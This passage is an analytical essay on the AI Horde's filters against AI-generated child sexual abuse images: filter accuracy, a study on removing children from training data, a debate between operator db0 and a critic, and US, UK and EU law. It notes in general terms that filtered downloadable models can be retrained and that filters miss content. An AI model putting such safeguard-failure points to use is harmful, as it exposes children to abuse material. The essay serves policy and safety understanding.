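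On Lemmy, this is acceptable for the sake of keeping abuse images off a server, because the harm is usually just that a meme gets removed. The proportion of correct flags is probably higher on the Horde, where some people deliberately try to make forbidden pictures. But nobody has published that figure, so a flag is enough reason to withhold a picture but weak grounds for treating the person who requested it as an abuser.

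### Removing children from the training data

Checking every picture would matter less if image models could not generate sexual images of children. Removing abuse images from the training data does not guarantee this, because a model that can generate both children and naked adults may be able to combine the two. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend excluding pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content.

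Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether developers can filter pictures of children out of training data. They tried more than 20 automatic detection methods, which used pictures, captions or both. On a set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the method that found the most children caught 93.9 percent of the pictures that contained one. It also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children, and nearly two thirds of the pictures it removed showed no child. An image-only method wrongly flagged 10.9 percent but caught 87.9 percent of the pictures with children. In a training set of billions of pictures, even the best method would miss millions of pictures of children.

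Creţu and colleagues then compared image models they had trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They could not lawfully or ethically try to generate abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made the substitute somewhat harder to produce. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when people can download the model and train it further to restore what the filter removed. The filtered models also became worse at generating related subjects, such as playgrounds, and at generating young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother".

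A child in glasses is an imperfect stand-in for abuse material, and the models in the study were built on a much smaller scale than commercial ones. The result is still directly relevant to the AI Horde, which relies on downloadable models that other people trained. db0 could not have cleaned their training data, and the study suggests that he would have needed his output check even with cleaned data.

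If filtering the training data misses an image of a child, that image can influence every picture the model later makes, on any computer. A mistake by the CLIP check affects only one picture, and db0 can correct the check in the next version of the worker software. But the check covers only the Horde, and the same model runs without it on a home computer. db0 pointed this out when he told a critic that the critic was free to run his own uncensored copy of the service.

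The detection figures also give some reason to be cautious about db0's claim of "very few false positives". Recent methods designed to find children could reduce false alarms only by missing more children. The Horde's task is easier in one respect because it blocks a picture of an apparent child only if the picture is also sexual. But that does not help with sexual pictures of young-looking adults, where the decision depends almost entirely on judging age.

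### Do any of these checks apply to text?

The CLIP check compares words with a picture, so it can't examine a story. Only the regex filter and any separate check on the reply could screen text, and no published source shows whether the Horde uses either on text requests today.

Some descriptions of the filtering are broad enough to include text. In March 2023, a few weeks after the text and image services merged, db0 wrote that the regex filter sat "before every request", but his post was about images. The AI Horde glossary also mentions checks that "prompts and outputs" comply with the law, without distinguishing text from images, and includes a warning that its entries may be out of date.

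More specific descriptions of the filtering mention only images. AI Horde's account of how a job proceeds lists a compulsory check for illegal content under image generation, but none for text workers. The prompt-replacement option is for image requests, and the privacy policy defines a prompt as text sent to generate an image.

The Horde's code includes a form for recording the results of a text check. The form has a field for CSAM, which is compulsory for images but optional for text. If a program leaves the field empty, the rule that always censors CSAM can't apply. The code shows that the Horde's software could handle a text filter, but it doesn't show that one is running.

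## Who should decide, and who is responsible

db0's announcement of the CLIP check drew a long argument in the comments. The main critic denied any interest in the banned pictures but called db0 a censor and accused him of doing child abusers a favour. Beneath the insults were four claims: the pictures harm no real child, they could replace real abuse material, one ban leads to others, and each volunteer should decide what to allow. The critic also made confident claims about American law, some of them wrong.

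### Do generated pictures harm children?

The critic objected to calling the pictures CSAM, arguing that an imaginary child cannot be abused. Similarly, they said, nobody would call a generated image of a punch a record of an assault.

The comparison works for a drawing of an invented character, but less well for photorealistic pictures, which can show real children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that offenders train image models on abuse photographs or on pictures of a particular child, and use generated images for grooming and blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks down abuse images, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The AI Horde's list of approved image models should keep such models out, but its filter can't distinguish an invented face from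 a real one.

The critic's most ambitious claim was that an unlimited supply of generated pictures would destroy the market for real ones. If buyers couldn't tell them apart, the critic reasoned, nobody would risk prison to make what a computer could supply for free. db0 called the benefits "dubious" without arguing the point.

The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2002. The government had argued that banning generated pictures would help eliminate the market for real ones, and the Court replied that if the two were interchangeable, the generated pictures would drive the real ones off the market. The Court was rebutting a weak argument, not reporting data. Its reasoning assumes that people make abuse images for money. Some do, but the factsheet also describes offenders who trade new images for entry to restricted forums. And someone who abuses a child out of sexual interest has no reason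 to stop because a computer can make pictures.

The critic said that "all statistics" showed that legalisation reduces abuse, but cited none. In a footnote to a 2026 ruling, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an appeals court said its own look at the research was "inconclusive". The court cited a US Sentencing Commission finding that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct. It also quoted the Commission's 2012 view that, according to most research, viewing such material does not cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. That 43.9 percent figure covers people who had been caught, so it can't show what the images caused. None of the cited work tested whether generated pictures replace real ones.

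The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse images in the US, says that AI-generated pictures of nonexistent children use up police time and make real victims harder to identify. This is a good argument against realistic pictures but doesn't apply to cartoons, since nobody will search for a cartoon character. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase in the factsheet implies that it found only 13 in 2024. These are counts of what analysts found, so they can't show whether abuse of real children rose or fell.

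The claim that generated pictures normalise abuse would also apply to cartoons, but less evidence supports it. In *Anderegg*, the government repeated arguments that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002 for lack of a strong, direct link to abuse. The appeals court noted that the government had added no new support for them.

### Who gets to choose

The critic predicted that the ban would spread to other content. They said that on social media, bans on real abuse images had led to bans on anime, then hate speech, then misinformation. Some AI Dungeon players had feared the same thing, and their fear was reasonable because the filter OpenAI offered Latitude also blocked sex and fantasy violence. The AI Horde's ban has not spread in this way so far, and its general NSFW filter is still optional for most users.

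The critic also warned that if even a volunteer project filtered its output, lawmakers would expect everyone to do so and would demand copyright filters next. EU lawmakers now require safeguards against AI-generated abuse images, but nothing suggests they took the idea from the Horde.

The critic's best proposal was to let each volunteer choose whether to accept these requests. The server would send them only to volunteers who accepted the risk, much as it already does with adult pictures. In the comments on *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, db0 answered that volunteers did not want to make such images, which is a poor answer to a proposal to ask them individually. His better reply was that pictures indistinguishable from real abuse material would also endanger the Horde's servers, a danger he called "an existential risk". A willing volunteer can accept a risk to their own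 computer, but not on behalf of everyone else who depends on the central server.

The critic pointed out that this could justify banning only realistic pictures, but the filter also blocks drawings. db0 did not respond to this point. He said he had no time to argue and that the critic was free to run an uncensored version of the software. Another commenter suggested generating pictures at home. The critic replied that, because of db0, anyone who ran an uncensored Horde would now be accused of siding with abusers.

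db0's suggestion gives the critic the software but not the community. According to AI Horde, anyone can start a private or public Horde, but separate Hordes share no workers, users or kudos, and the official one is the only public one. The critic would have to recruit volunteers from scratch. This seems fair to me as a way to settle who should choose, because it would show how many people really want to take the risk. It does nothing to protect children from whatever a private Horde produces.

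### What American law forbids

The critic was about half right to say that US law bans a fictional picture only if it is "virtually indistinguishable" from one of a real child, and that anything less realistic carries no legal risk.

Justice Kennedy (2002), in *Ashcroft v. The Free Speech Coalition*, wrote the Supreme Court's decision striking down a ban on pictures that merely appeared to show minors. Making them harmed no child, and the ban was not limited to obscene material. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which has separate rules for realistic and obscene pictures:

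- **Realistic pictures.** The Act bans computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child. This rule excludes drawings and cartoons, and a defendant can generally avoid conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to make the picture.
- **Obscene pictures.** The Act bans obscene pictures of minors in any medium, including cartoons, whether or not the child exists. A picture is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

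The critic overlooked the rule on obscene pictures. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that the law could not apply to him because the images showed no real children. The court disagreed because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case in March 2026 (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). Sexual drawings of children that are not obscene remain legal, but obscenity depends partly on a jury's view of community standards, which no filter can apply.

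*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* concerns a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic pictures of children and of sending some to a minor. The government concedes that the pictures show no actual child. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Lee (2026), that the government could not prosecute him for merely possessing obscene pictures of this kind at home. The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects private possession of obscene material in the home.

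The ruling leaves in place charges of producing the pictures, distributing them and sending them to a minor, so following the advice to generate pictures at home does not avoid the law either. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying precedents from before modern image generators, and two of them asked the Supreme Court for guidance. In November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

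*Stanley* would give the AI Horde little protection. The right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone else supply it or to send it across state lines, and a Horde request involves both.

Another commenter made the opposite mistake, insisting that all such images were already illegal by definition. The definition they quoted came from model legislation published in 2018, a template for lawmakers that has no legal force of its own.

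### British and European law

British law is stricter. According to the factsheet, making, possessing or distributing abuse images is already illegal, even if AI generated them. The law covers both photograph-like pictures and "prohibited images", which can include drawings.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create these images, including a program or an online service. People who did not know what they had, and had no cause to suspect it, have a defence. The government says the offence will not criminalise ordinary AI developers whose models others misuse. Someone who set up a private Horde and removed its filter to make these images might well be "adapting" a service. In August 2026, the official legislation site listed the section as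 not yet in force.

The AI Horde's privacy policy names Luxembourg as its country, so EU law matters most to its operator. New bans in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, companies may not market AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material, or systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The Act also bans deployers, the people or organisations that use AI systems, from using them to create such material.

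db0 adopted his filter by choice, but it may now be the kind of safeguard the law requires. How far the ban covers the Horde is unclear. The AI Act defines marketing in terms of commercial activity, and its definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use. It isn't obvious how those terms apply to a free service run by a non-profit, or to a hobbyist lending it a graphics card. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, says that the ban also covers "putting into service", which may include more non-commercial projects.

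EU criminal law is changing as well. The existing 2011 directive covers realistic pictures of nonexistent children but lets member states exempt pictures that a person makes and keeps privately, if there is no risk of them spreading. A picture that a stranger's computer makes and sends over the internet would be very unlikely to qualify. In June 2026 negotiators agreed on a replacement. It would criminalise designing, adapting or distributing AI systems to produce abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. The WeProtect Global Alliance, a child-protection group, expected formal adoption in the autumn. Member states would then have to add the changes to their own criminal law.

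Naming Luxembourg in a privacy policy does not exempt anyone from other countries' laws. If someone in Leeds requests a picture and a volunteer in Texas generates it, British, American and EU law may all be relevant.

Most of these rules do not cover written stories. The British offence concerns images, and the new EU ban covers images, video and audio. The PROTECT Act's rules apply to visual depictions, but older American obscenity law can apply to text. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another federal appeals court upheld convictions that included some for obscene emails about children. Australia's definition of abuse material explicitly includes text. People who use KoboldAI or the Horde for text therefore still face some legal risk, though less than those who request pictures.

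### One request, five parties

Suppose that someone asks the AI Horde for a sexual picture of a child, and both the regex filter and the CLIP check miss it. Five parties had some part in the result:

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | What they were asking for, unless a language model wrote the prompt | The prompt, model and settings | All of it |
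| Front-end maker | Usually nothing, if the program runs on the requester's device | The options on offer, including prompt replacement | Some requests, though the requester could switch front ends |
| Model maker | Nothing about this request, but a good deal about the training | Training data and the decision to publish | Some of the model's ability to make such pictures, before release |
| Operator | The prompt and internet address | The server, filters, approved image models and bans | The request, or delivery of the picture, with a better filter |
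| Worker | Usually nothing, though their computer handled the prompt and picture | Which models to run and whether to accept adult jobs | The job, by refusing adult requests |

The requester is the most culpable, and prosecutors have prosecuted requesters. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* describes a 2026 trial of a man who had used an AI image website to depict celebrities as sexually abused minors. But AI Dungeon banned players for passages the model had written, and requesters on the Horde could also be wrongly blamed when a language model writes their image prompts.

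The volunteer has the strongest excuse. The American charges in *Anderegg* all require that the defendant acted "knowingly", and the standard worker software does not show volunteers what it makes. The critic compared a volunteer to someone who rents out a remote computer to a customer who fakes a picture in Photoshop. The comparison is reasonable with respect to knowledge, but a Horde volunteer has more control because they choose the models and decide whether to accept adult jobs.

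None of the defendants in these cases was a volunteer who had unknowingly run a stranger's prompt, so the law is untested on this point. A court might have to decide what a volunteer knows after software on their computer has marked several pictures as CSAM. A volunteer who deliberately disabled the check would have a much weaker defence. Even an innocent volunteer could lose their computer to a police search.

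AI Horde documentation describes storing finished pictures with Cloudflare, a cloud company, and giving the requester a download link, whereas the critic also assumed that a picture exists only briefly in the memory of the volunteer's computer before being sent off. The operator may therefore be hosting an illegal picture as well as arranging its production, which supports db0's concern about the servers. Britain's separate new offence of running internet services for abusers requires an intention to facilitate abuse, so an operator who was unaware of a picture would not be guilty of it.

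### Is the AI Horde like BitTorrent?

db0 has compared the AI Horde to BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers. In *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* he was defending people who charged money for front ends built on the Horde. He wrote in capitals that "we do not control how others integrate with the AI Horde", and argued that nobody blames the BitTorrent protocol when someone sells a program that uses it, or adds malware to one.

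This is a fair defence of the Horde's software, which anyone can copy and run, but it is much less convincing for the official service. The service's central server reads every prompt and chooses which worker will run it. Volunteers need special permission to offer image models that aren't on an approved list. Unlisted text models are allowed but earn less kudos. Moderators can flag users and stop their workers from receiving jobs. BitTorrent's designers have no such control over the files its users exchange.

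A BitTorrent tracker, a server that helps users find one another, is a closer match. db0 made this comparison when he wrote that people who disliked his rules could host their own Horde, just as anyone can host a tracker with their own rules. But a tracker's operator does not normally handle the files, whereas the Horde handles the prompts and the finished pictures.

db0 did not claim that his lack of control excused everything. In the same post he wrote that if a service found a way to let people bypass the CSAM filter, he would have to act against it, even at the cost of an endless game of cat and mouse. His statement about integrations is therefore best read as a decision not to police business models. It would be a bad excuse for ignoring a front end that specialised in illegal requests.

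The ban on the Horde's own Discord bot shows how clumsy the Horde's control can be. All the bot's requests reached the central server from one address, so blocking the people who asked for forbidden pictures meant blocking everyone who used the bot. The ban penalized the bot's developer and innocent users, while the people who wrote the prompts could move to another front end.

The bot's developer could have had it check prompts or block individual users before the Horde blocked everybody, since bots can read the requests they pass on. The bot could also link users to their Horde accounts, and banning the offending account might have spared the others. Anonymous requests would still be a problem. By spring 2023 a replacement bot was on 365 chat servers, so a mistaken block could affect a lot of people.

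### Does hosting no models settle the matter for KoboldAI?

KoboldAI used to offer the AI Horde through an address on its own website. By the end, the address only mirrored Haidra's service, but a visitor could easily have thought KoboldAI ran it. KoboldAI retired the address, citing a "changing AI landscape" and a wish to distinguish the two groups' services "and the corresponding responsibilities". It denied any falling-out and said it fully trusted Haidra to moderate the Horde. KoboldAI's software still connects to the Horde.

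It makes sense to separate KoboldAI's responsibilities from Haidra's. KoboldAI does not receive the prompts people send to the Horde and can't ban anyone from it, so complaints about a particular request should go to Haidra. KoboldAI also hosts no models, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks it should have blocked a particular story.

Running no server is a poor answer to criticism of the models themselves. KoboldAI publishes Erebus under its own name, and people in its community chose the training stories. Running no server doesn't show whether anyone removed stories about underage characters before training, and if nobody did, KoboldAI can't correct the copies people have already downloaded.

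KoboldAI could answer this criticism without hosting anything, by describing how its model makers screen their training stories and testing whether new models sexualise children when the prompt does not ask for it. A publisher can do both before release, whereas a volunteer who downloads Erebus has only the model card for information.
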